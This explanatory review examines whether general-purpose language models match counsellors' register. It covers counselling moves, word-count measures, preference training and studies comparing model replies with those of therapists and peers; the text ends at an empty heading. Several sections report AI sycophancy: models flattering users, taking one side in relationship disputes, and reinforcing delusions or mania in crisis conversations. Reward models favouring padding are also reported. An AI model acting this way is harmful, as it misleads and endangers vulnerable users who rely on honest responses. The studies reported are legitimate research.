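# Can general-purpose language models match counsellors' language without domain fine-tuning?

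## What counsellors' language is, and what it would mean to match it

General-purpose language models are computer programs that produce text in response to text. Developers train them on a very wide range of writing, then use human judgements to adjust them for many uses, from drafting letters to writing code. Nobody built them specifically for counselling, but many people now describe problems to them, such as a family quarrel or a long depression. Developers who want a model closer to a counsellor can use domain fine-tuning, which means training it further on text from counselling, such as session transcripts. Testing how closely a model matches counsellors' language without this step requires some account of what that language is.

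"Counsellor" here means any trained helper, from a clinical psychologist to a supervised crisis-line volunteer. A peer supporter has no clinical training and helps from shared experience, often in an online community.

Linguists use the term "register" for the way people speak in a particular situation or occupation. It includes how long they speak, their words, grammar and tone, and what they use each utterance to do. A friend who hears about a quarrel may take sides, tell a similar story of their own and propose a plan, all within a minute. A counsellor hearing about the same quarrel usually says less about themselves and turns the conversation back to the client more often.

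### What each move is for

A counselling move is what an utterance does for the client. Many of the standard definitions come from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people with mixed feelings about changing something, such as their drinking. Its core skills appear in *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a guide from SAMHSA, the US government agency for substance abuse and mental health services.

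An open question invites the client to tell a story, while a closed question can be answered with a yes, a no or a fact. "Tell me about..." counts as an open question even though it isn't grammatically a question. SAMHSA recommends that counsellors offer two or three reflections after each open question before asking another, because a run of questions can feel like an interrogation.

A reflection restates the client's feeling or meaning so that the client can confirm or correct it. In the guide's worked example, a client drinks because he is lonely. The counsellor considers what "lonely" might mean (a lost spouse, trouble making friends, nothing to say to the family), picks the most likely meaning given the rest of the conversation, and offers it as a statement: "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." If the client expands on this, the guess was good; if not, the counsellor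 forms another. A simple reflection stays close to the client's words, while a complex one adds meaning that the client has not yet expressed.

An affirmation names a client's strength or effort. SAMHSA distinguishes it from praise such as "I am proud of you", which focuses on the counsellor, whereas an affirmation might describe how hard the client has worked. Validation, which tells clients that a feeling makes sense, is hard to place in these categories. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026), an analysis of Japanese text counselling, classifies it as reflection and reserves affirmation for strengths, motives and actions.

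Minimal responses are very short utterances, such as "I see" or "uh-huh", that let the client go on talking. They carry almost no content, but *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) describes them as a basic counselling skill because they show attention without taking over the conversation.

Information and advice can look alike. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, distinguish them by whether the counsellor puts pressure on the client. Stating a drinking guideline in neutral words counts as information, while telling a client what would be best for her counts as persuasion. The manual has a separate, milder category for cases where the client asked for an opinion, or where the counsellor sought permission or explicitly left the choice to her. Motivational interviewers distrust unrequested advice because of what SAMHSA calls the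 "righting reflex", the impulse to steer the client towards a particular change, which tends to make the client argue for the other side. The textbook chapter *Core skills for mental health care* warns more mildly against giving advice before understanding the problem.

Suppose a client writes: "I keep putting off ringing my sister. It's been six weeks and I feel awful about it." Five possible answers:

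| Move | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal response | "That sounds hard." | 3 |
| Open question | "What do you imagine happening when she picks up?" | 9 |
| Affirmation | "You could have let this slide, and you're still trying to put it right." | 14 |
| Reflection | "You miss her, and the longer you leave it the harder it gets to pick up the phone." | 18 |
| Advice | "You could text her first. A short message saying you've been thinking of her would break the silence, and then you can agree a time to talk, so that the call doesn't come out of the blue." | 37 |

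All five replies are kind and grammatical, but they would affect the client quite differently. The reflection includes a guess that she misses her sister, which she never said and may well reject. The advice assumes that the obstacle is how to begin, so its 37 words address the wrong problem if the silence followed a bitter argument.

### Counting words and coding moves

Researchers have two main ways of turning such talk into numbers. One is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that checks each word of a text against word lists and reports what share of the text falls under each list. Chung and Pennebaker, from the laboratory that developed it, describe how groups of judges rated how closely about 2,000 words and word stems fit several dozen categories, including negative emotions, pronouns, articles and religion. In the reflection above, two of the 18 words are "you", so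 second-person pronouns make up 11 per cent.

LIWC also combines categories into four summary scores from 0 to 100. Qiu and Tay (2022) explain these in detail in *A mixed-method comparison of therapist and client language across four therapeutic approaches*. Analytical thinking rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs and negations. Clout, a measure of confidence and attention to the other person, rises with "you" and "we" and falls with words like "perhaps". Emotional tone compares positive words with negative ones, with 50 as neutral. Authenticity rises with "I" and other signs of self-expression, though Qiu and Tay warn that therapists use the word differently.

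To code by move, someone has to read the counsellor's talk, split it into utterances, each a complete thought, and give each one a label from a fixed list. A small change in grammar can change the label. In an example from Moyers and colleagues' manual, a client complains about a mother who wants independence but rings four times a day. The reply "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" is a complex reflection, but it becomes a question if reworded to begin "Are you having...".

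Coding systems list different moves and draw the boundaries between them differently. *Primary Therapist Response Modes* (Elliott, Hill and colleagues, 1987) compared six systems on seven therapy sessions and found six moves common to all of them: question, information, advice, reflection, interpretation and self-disclosure. Affirmation is not among the six. Qi counts "that sounds difficult" as a minimal response, whereas Inaba's sample reflection is "That must have been painful for you," so two papers published in the same month could label the top row of the table above differently. Figures for how often counsellors reflect are therefore hard to compare across studies.

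### No single professional register

Carl Rogers, Fritz Perls and Albert Ellis, leading figures of three different schools of therapy, once interviewed the same client on film. Meara, Pepinsky and colleagues (1981), in *Semantic communication and expectations for counseling across three theoretical orientations*, ran excerpts through a language-analysis program and found that the three differed significantly in the verb phrases they used. Brunink and Schroeder (1979), in *Verbal therapeutic behavior*, found that the expert therapists they compared communicated empathy in similar ways but differed in how much they guided the client directly and how much they disclosed about themselves.

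The largest of these comparisons is Qiu and Tay's. They took 155 English-language sessions, about a million words from 38 therapist-client pairs, and scored each speaker with LIWC. The sessions came from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits; humanistic therapy, which relies on an accepting listener and the client's own capacity to find a way; psychoanalysis, which looks for unconscious conflicts; and eclectic therapy, which mixes methods. These are the therapists' averages:

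| School | Clout | Emotional tone | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 89.6 | 66.5 | 47.5 |
| Eclectic | 88.3 | 63.3 | 46.1 |
| Humanistic | 76.7 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Psychoanalytic | 70.8 | 52.2 | 56.4 |

CBT therapists sounded the most confident and the most positive. Humanistic therapists had the lowest emotional tone, slightly below that of their own clients, perhaps because they reflected clients' negative feelings back to them. In one extract, a client calls it "a little embarrassing" to be in therapy, and the therapist answers that it is embarrassing and uncomfortable. This is attentive listening, but it lowers the LIWC score for emotional tone. The therapists labelled their own schools and nobody checked the quality of the sessions, so the averages describe how these therapists talked, not how therapists should talk. A cheerful, assured reply from a model would be close to the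 CBT averages and far from the humanistic ones, so a finding that a model "doesn't sound like a therapist" depends on which therapists it is compared with.

Counsellors' language also depends on the channel. By Qi's count, minimal responses make up about 21 per cent of counsellors' turns in a set of English face-to-face transcripts, against 4 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in Japanese text counselling. The languages differ too, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the channel. Some of it can, because a counsellor can murmur "mm-hm" without effort or interrupting the client, whereas typing it takes up a turn.

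A counsellor who answers a question posted on a website usually gets one message and writes one answer. The counsellor can't offer a reflection and wait to see whether it was right, or ask a question and build on the reply, so the answer has to include all the information, advice and reassurance the person will get. A 200-word reply from a model looks fairly ordinary next to such an answer, even though it looks bloated next to a counselling chat.

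### Which moves go with better sessions

If registers vary this much, it would help to know which parts matter to clients. *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) examined what clients said immediately after each counsellor move in 92 single-session motivational interviews with college students about their drinking. Reflections and open questions drew out more reasons both to change and not to change. Closed questions and information drew out fewer of both, and the students moved to other subjects. Affirmation was the only move followed by more arguments for change and fewer against it.

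Affirmation also stands out in Inaba's much larger analysis of 6,589 hour-long text sessions in Japanese. The sessions were role-plays conducted by professional counsellors or trainees, and the person playing the client scored each one out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, labelled all 306,495 counsellor utterances with one of 11 moves, and it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Affirmations made up 9.9 per cent of utterances in the best-rated third of sessions, against 6.5 per cent in the worst-rated third. Questions were less common in the best sessions, at roughly 29 per cent against 37 per cent in the worst. Rates of reflection, the move most valued in motivational interviewing, were similar in the two groups (20.4 against 18.4 per cent). Suggestions were slightly more common in the better sessions, so the results don't support the view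 that good counsellors avoid giving advice.

The correlation between affirmation and falling distress was a modest 0.20. When Inaba used the Japanese pattern to predict emotional improvement in English conversations with untrained supporters, the correlation fell to 0.07. Counsellors were a little more likely to affirm after a more distressed message, which counts against the idea that they only compliment clients who have already cheered up. Still, affirmation may not explain the fall in distress, because skilled counsellors may do many other things well at the same time. The clients were also acting. Inaba warns that the result doesn't justify having models compliment people indiscriminately, which can become sycophancy.

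### Three senses of "match"

A claim that a model matches counsellors' language could mean that its replies are similar in style to a counsellor's, with the same length, vocabulary, grammar and tone. Word counts and LIWC help assess this. The claim could instead mean that the model makes the same moves, such as asking, reflecting or saying almost nothing when a counsellor would. Judging this requires the conversation so far, because a reflection that helps in the second minute may irritate the client after ten others.

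Or the claim could be that the reply is appropriate and safe for this person. Trainers already assess human helpers on this. WHO/UNICEF's *Foundational helping skills training manual* defines competency as how well a helper performs each skill, and avoiding harm is part of the aim. One common rating scale, ENACT, runs from 1 for harmful behaviour to 4 for advanced skill. *Piloting competency assessments for an evidence-based brief psychological intervention with Arabic-speaking non-specialists* gives examples of the lowest level, including criticising a client's concerns and lecturing a client on religious or legal reasons against self-harm. The thirteen helpers in that Swiss pilot, most of them Syrian refugees, reached competence on 65 per cent of the items, and none reached it in asking for the client's own explanation of the problem. Real helpers' skills are uneven, so a model could match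 them and still miss things a supervisor would want.

Matching counsellors' language in one sense doesn't guarantee matching it in the others. "That sounds hard" has the right style but is useless to a client who has just asked which number to ring for an urgent appointment. If a client reports having skipped meals all week, the reply "You've shown real determination" has a counsellor's warmth and fits the definition of an affirmation, but it rewards the behaviour that is hurting the client. Conversely, a blunt instruction to call an ambulance sounds nothing like counselling, but it is the right reply to someone with crushing chest pain.

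Coding systems also separate the type of response from its quality. In the scheme that *Counseling discourse as a speech event* revises and extends, coders classify responses without regard to their quality. Moyers and colleagues have coders count moves and separately rate the whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy. A counsellor whose reflections keep misreading the client gets many reflection codes but an empathy rating of 2.

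### How developers and users change what a model writes

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in enormous quantities of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. A model at this stage can continue a recipe or a legal contract in the appropriate register, but it has no consistent way of answering people.

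Models learn that manner from training on human feedback. People write example answers for the model to imitate, or they compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model's weights to make answers like the favoured ones more likely, which is called preference training. Often a second model learns to predict people's choices and scores far more answers than people could read.

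Prompting does not change a model's weights. A user or developer writes instructions or adds a few example exchanges, which affect the model's reply because they are part of the text it is continuing. They stop affecting it once they are no longer in the input. Qi, for instance, told models to prefer a minimal response while a client was still expressing a feeling or describing an experience.

With retrieval, a program searches a stored collection, perhaps of clinical guidelines or past counselling sessions, each time a message arrives, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input alongside the message. For the note about the sister, it might find three earlier exchanges about estranged relatives. Again, the model's weights don't change, and the result can be no better than the collection and the search allow.

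Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, narrower body of text. It changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour persists without instructions in the prompt. For counselling, the model is usually trained to predict the helper's side of many recorded conversations. The helpers may be trained counsellors or peer supporters, who talk differently from each other. The helper may also be another language model, whose dialogues are called synthetic counselling data and, by Qi's count, contain almost no minimal responses.

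## What general training teaches a model about counselling talk

Ordinary training may pull a general-purpose model away from counsellors' register for three reasons. Real sessions are private, so a model sees few of them in pretraining. The people who then rate its answers, one at a time, may favour complete and agreeable replies over ones that hold back. Tuning a model to follow instructions also seems to change its grammar and style in every kind of writing. Anvari and Wehbe's *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human feedback makes models polite and useful, so they agree with users whom a therapist would challenge, but it is a position paper and reports no experiment. Other researchers have tested parts of the argument, mostly on text unrelated to counselling.

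### Few real sessions are public

The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that counsellors can't share what clients tell them without explicit consent. Researchers have therefore built public collections indirectly. Qi describes three methods: transcribing public counselling videos, recording role-plays with trained counsellors, and rewriting the client's side of online chats to protect privacy.

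The collections of counselling conversations are small. The survey *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) includes AnnoMI, with 133 English conversations in motivational interviewing; MI-TAGS, with 242; and RealCBT, with 76 in cognitive behavioural therapy. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports a search of the literature and public repositories for authentic counselling text, which found four usable datasets. These yielded 1,576 conversations, but 1,212 of them had only one client message to answer. Only 364 showed how a counsellor responded to what the client said next. Alexander Street, which supplies counselling materials to academics, has a larger collection. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) used 1,610 of its sessions, though they came from just 37 clients.

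The web has far more advice columns, forum threads, self-help articles and textbooks about personal trouble than counselling transcripts. In most of them, someone explains or advises at length. A model learning to predict what follows an account of a family quarrel would therefore train on a lot of advice and very few replies like "You miss her."

This step is an inference, because the figures above count datasets that researchers can use, not the text used to pretrain any model. That text may also include books and video transcripts that no one has packaged as a counselling dataset. Even if counselling talk is a tiny share of the pretraining text, the total is so large that a model could still have enough to learn from.

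### Raters judge one reply at a time

Preference training uses a second model, called a reward model, that learns to predict raters' choices by giving each reply a score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers the first of two replies is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 52.5 per cent if the first reply's score is 0.1 higher.

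Developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores without moving too far from its starting behaviour. In theory, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Suppose β is 0.05 and two replies were equally likely at first. If one scores 0.1 higher, it becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, although raters would prefer it only 52.5 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical result and the numbers vary, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

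A minimal response is at a disadvantage when raters judge single replies, because most of its value lies in what the client says next. A rater who compares "That sounds hard" with 200 words of sympathy, suggestions and a helpline number doesn't see how the client responds, and may reasonably find the longer reply more helpful. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from experiments on general questions.

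In those experiments, people had only a weak preference for longer replies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the replies people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and that polite phrases were about equally common in both. Some reward models also favour longer answers only modestly. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked the best of five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its choices were 7.5 per cent longer on average than the rejected answers, and it picked the longest answer 30.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

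Longer answers may also contain more useful material, so Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the effect of padding by having a language model rewrite answers to be wordier, more list-like, more technical, more agreeable or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of reward models and LLM judges (language models used to score replies) with the majority choice of three people. The models chose the list version 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent. Across the five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

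Reward models seem to turn modest patterns in their training data into general rules, so it's too simple to say that raters want padding. In that data, when only one of two replies had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. LLM judges have similar biases, which matters when researchers use them to score short counselling replies.

Penalising length is an obvious remedy, but when Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty, its answers became more confident as well as shorter, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. They call this shift of training pressure from one superficial feature to another "reward bias substitution". None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule it out. In counselling, a model trained with a length penalty might learn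 to be brief by giving assured verdicts rather than tentative reflections, but they did not test this.

### Agreement that goes too far

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes two well-known pieces of evidence. Sharma and colleagues analysed human feedback data from Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

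The evidence doesn't establish how much of models' sycophancy comes from human feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the causes cleanly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate.

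That last finding matters because validating a client's feelings is a legitimate part of counselling. If a client says she feels awful about not ringing her sister, a counsellor can say that the feeling makes sense. If she says that her sister is selfish and doesn't deserve a call, a counsellor can reflect her anger without judging the sister's character. A model that has learned to be agreeable may validate the anger and also agree that the sister is selfish.

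*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 such conversations from March and April 2026. In those about relationships, Claude sometimes agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Counsellors usually hear only one side too, but they are trained for it. The overall rate of sycophancy was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side of a story. The data fit that explanation but don't test it.

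### Tuning changes the grammar

The third step has the most direct evidence. A base model has only been pretrained. Instruction tuning, usually with some preference training, turns it into an assistant. Developers release both versions of some open models, so researchers can compare them.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave models roughly the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the human author's own continuation by counting 66 features of grammar and vocabulary that linguists use to tell registers apart.

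The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates. The tuned versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in a denser, more noun-heavy style. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "she hesitated, *fearing an argument*") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 2.1 times. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and "solace" 95 times. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

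In this style, the reflection "You miss her, and the longer you leave it the harder it gets to pick up the phone" might become "Your avoidance reflects a longing for connection, making reconciliation feel increasingly difficult." The meaning is similar, but the second version sounds like a case report.

Later work mostly agrees. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best overall among the models they tested. The difference between the base and tuned versions of GPT-3.5 varied in size by genre, and the tuned version failed completely on some texts. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer, tuned models wrote news with less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than older, untuned models, though the models' age could also explain the difference.

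*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for counselling because it includes spontaneous conversation. Seven tuned open models wrote dialogue from a description of the situation, such as who was speaking and what about, without seeing any of the original. The researchers then measured how far each model's mix of features was from that of recorded British conversations. In all five registers tested, every model was further from human text than two samples of human text were from each other, and conversation was one of the harder registers. All seven models wrote conversation that was less "involved" than real talk, meaning less personal and interactive and more informational.

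These findings don't prove that preference training is the cause. Reinhart and colleagues note that developers don't publicly document instruction tuning, so the cause can't be narrowed down further. Nieth and colleagues only hypothesise that tuning plays a role. They point out that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human text than Llama 3.3, tuned on over 10 million, in four of the five registers, but not in conversation, the register closest to counselling.

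### What a model can learn without session transcripts

Public text contains a lot of explicit teaching about counselling. Guides and manuals that define reflections and open questions also give worked examples, often next to a bad reply and an explanation of what is wrong with it. A trainee counsellor might learn more from a page like that than from an hour of unannotated conversation, and a model might too.

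Demonstrations of counselling are also public. *DiaCBT* (2025) collected 53 transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy from the American Psychological Association's website and related books. Nearly all had more than 100 utterances, and 33 of the transcripts covered six complete courses of therapy. This is a tiny amount of text compared with what models see in pretraining, but it shows how sessions open, develop and end.

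General-purpose models can recognise counselling moves, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Inaba's study. Recognising a reflection is easier than producing the right one at the right moment, but a model that had learned nothing about counselling could hardly recognise one.

The evidence on tuning also supports the view that general-purpose models can match counsellors' language without domain fine-tuning. If base models can continue a podcast or an academic article in roughly the right grammar, then pretraining teaches many registers, including some far from an assistant's usual manner. The assistant style would then be a default that a user could change by asking.

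It is less clear how easily this style changes. Reinhart and colleagues explicitly asked the tuned models to match a given style, but the models still drifted from it. In Nieth and colleagues' tests, including up to three examples in the prompt usually made little difference, although it helped one small Llama model a great deal with fiction and news. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models imitated review writers, and each kept a recognisable style of its own. Four of them, including GPT-5.2, remained far from the human writers' styles, while the other two came closer and varied their style more.

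A counsellor's manner may be easier for a model to imitate than an author's grammar, because it is easier to describe in a prompt. Few people could say how many participial clauses they want, but anyone can ask for two sentences, no advice and one open question. These are the features that most obviously separate a counselling chat from an assistant's answer.

### Clinicians now help with post-training

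Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including instruction tuning and preference training. For the leading commercial models, general raters no longer provide all the guidance for this stage, although the argument so far assumes they do.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts, while others rated or analysed the models' replies. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, used them in post-training, and reported these results for an updated GPT-5:

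| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies, estimated from real use | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use an earlier GPT-5 as the baseline. OpenAI also chose difficult conversations for both the clinicians' ratings and the automated tests. The clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a model can't satisfy all of them.

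These figures measure whether a reply is appropriate and safe, not whether it sounds like a counsellor. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply avoids confirming the belief, offers calming exercises and suggests people he could contact. But it is more than 300 words long, with headings, a numbered list and two sets of bullet points. Few counsellors would type that in a chat, so involving clinicians evidently doesn't remove the assistant's format.

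OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50 per cent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm after the company worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and training.

Anthropic said in December 2025 that its training on conversations about suicide and self-harm combines human feedback with data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character, and that in-house experts help decide what Claude should do. Its results also show that judging single replies isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 56 per cent of longer scenarios. The newer Opus 4.5 reached 86 per cent on the longer ones. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap.

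By April 2026 Anthropic was also training its models to be less sycophantic about relationships, a subject of many ordinary counselling sessions. It built synthetic scenarios from the ways users push back. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, but the models also differed in other ways, and the company does not claim that the new data caused the drop.

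In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write that clinical, engineering and safety teams work on Gemini's responses. They say Google has trained the model not to reinforce false beliefs and to distinguish gently between subjective experience and fact, but they give no performance figures.

Independent testing confirms that newer models reinforce delusions and mania less often. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of conversations, compared with about 2 to 36 per cent for the newest models. Automated judges scored the conversations using definitions that Transluce had developed with over 30 clinical experts. The study didn't test why the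 models improved, though clinicians' work in post-training is a likely explanation.

"Without domain fine-tuning" is therefore an imprecise description of a leading commercial model. Training on synthetic conversations about relationships, or on replies that psychologists wrote, is very close to domain fine-tuning, even if the product is still a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on its clinicians' ideal responses or used them only for evaluation. None of the three companies says in its account how much mental health data it used in training.

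Researchers who test a model with undisclosed training data "without fine-tuning" can only mean that they didn't fine-tune it themselves. If it reflects and asks questions like a counsellor, the cause could be broad pretraining or a few thousand carefully written fine-tuning examples from its developer, and outsiders can't tell which. A cleaner test would need a model with open training data, such as Apertus, which Nieth and colleagues recommend for tracing where stylistic habits come from.

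## Measuring the wording of single replies

Researchers can measure how far a model's wording is from a human helper's by giving the model a message that people have already answered and comparing the text of the replies. Software can compare thousands of replies this way, but the result depends heavily on who wrote the human replies, and few of these studies used replies from professionals.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of therapists' and language models' answers in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*. The human answers came from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answer strangers' questions about depression, anxiety, relationships and other troubles. The researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 845 of these questions, three times each, without added instructions because they wanted the answers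 an ordinary user would get.

Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They collected 24,114 posts from 55 mental health forums on Reddit and 138,758 replies from other members, then had GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B answer the same posts. The Reddit members were peer supporters, so the study compares the models with people who have had similar troubles rather than with counsellors.

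### Longer replies, longer words

GPT-4-Turbo's replies to the Reddit posts averaged 160 words, about twice the members' 77. Wang and colleagues instead report the differences between model and therapist answers as effect sizes. Across random pairs of one model answer and one therapist answer, the effect size is the share in which the model's answer scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. Zero means that neither tends to score higher. ChatGPT's effect size of 0.96 for length means that its answer would be longer in about 98 per cent of pairs.

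| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.96 | +0.66 | +0.95 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +0.94 | +0.77 | +0.91 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.65 | +0.41 | +0.67 |
| Hedging words | +0.79 | +0.54 | +0.27 |
| First-person words | −0.21 | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| Ease of reading | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.71 |

The most consistent finding in this literature is that models write longer replies. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, ChatGPT's replies to couple-therapy scenarios were 1.91 times as long as therapists', and they contained more nouns and adjectives even after the researchers controlled for length. *One Question, Four Voices* (2026) compared advice for people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease and found that the type of author (peer, clinician or model) accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the number of sentences.

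Length also affects some of the other measures. Wang and colleagues scored vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the square root of the total. A 400-word answer needs only twice as many different words as a 100-word answer to get the same score, so part of the apparent richness may come from length.

Readability formulas are less mysterious than their names suggest. Saha and colleagues used the Coleman–Liau index, which estimates how many years of US schooling a text demands:

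score = 0.0588 × L − 0.296 × S − 15.8

The Coleman–Liau index estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text as 0.0588L − 0.296S − 15.8, where L is the number of letters per 100 words and S is the number of sentences per 100 words. The reflection "You miss her, and the longer you leave it the harder it gets to pick up the phone" has 63 letters and one sentence in 18 words, so L is 350, S is about 5.6 and the score is about 3. The stiffer version, "Your avoidance reflects a longing for connection, making reconciliation feel increasingly difficult," has 87 letters in 12 words, so L is 725, S is about 8.3 and the score is about 24. That score is too high, because the sentence doesn't take 24 years of schooling to understand. The index works better on longer passages, and it measures little except the length of words and sentences.

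GPT-4-Turbo's replies averaged 11.2 on this index and the Reddit members' averaged 6.6, so the model's text was harder to read. Wang and colleagues instead used the Flesch score, on which higher numbers mean easier text, and also found all three models' replies harder to read than the therapists'. The abstracts of both papers describe the models' replies as more readable, which contradicts these measurements.

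The readability of a model's text also depends on the task. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), ChatGPT had to answer psychiatric patients' questions in under 100 words, and its answers had an average Flesch score of 60.5, roughly the reading level of a 14-year-old. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information* tested eight newer models on general information for the public. On one group of topics, Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote the easiest text, which scored only 27.

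None of these human answers came from a session, where a counsellor doesn't have to fit everything into one message. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that across 34 transcripts of real motivational interviews, the psychiatrist's median utterance was 7 words long, while three models responding in the same conversations had medians of 27 to 46. A model that matched the length of Counsel Chat answers would still talk far too much in such a session.

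### Who says "I"

The widest gap in pronouns between GPT-4-Turbo and the Reddit members was in the first person. As counted by the program LIWC, "I", "me" and "my" made up 5.8 per cent of the members' words and 1.7 per cent of the model's. That is four or five uses in a member's average reply of 77 words, and about three in the model's average reply of 160. The rates for Llama and Mistral were under 1 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo used "you" more often than the members did (4.7 against 3.4 per cent) and words about the past much less often (1.3 against 3.5 per cent).

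These numbers fit what Saha and colleagues saw when they read 50 of the posts and their replies. Members told their own stories, took sides and asked follow-up questions. When someone asked about experiences with Lexapro, an antidepressant, one member wrote that it hadn't worked and another that it had stopped their hot flashes. The model usually acknowledged the difficulty, described benefits and side effects neutrally, and recommended a professional or a support group. It couldn't honestly offer experiences like the members' because it has never taken medication.

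All three models used fewer first-person words than the therapists on Counsel Chat, which suggests that a low rate of "I" does not bring models closer to counsellors. The paper describes these figures as counts rather than rates, and the therapists' answers were much shorter, so the difference per hundred words must be larger than the table suggests. Counsellors say little about their own lives, but they can use "I" without disclosing anything, as in "I'd encourage you to call her" or "I wonder what stops you". The models may lack the sense of a particular person addressing the reader.

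Counts of hedging words, such as "possibly" and "it depends", need the opposite correction. All three models used more of them than the therapists did, but longer answers have more room for them. Llama's answers were longer than the therapists' almost as consistently as ChatGPT's were, yet its effect size for hedging was only 0.27, so Llama may well have hedged less often per hundred words than the therapists. Counting them also doesn't distinguish hedges that offer a guess for the client to correct, such as "It might be that you miss her", from those that protect the writer, such as "results may vary".

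### Warm wording and good answers

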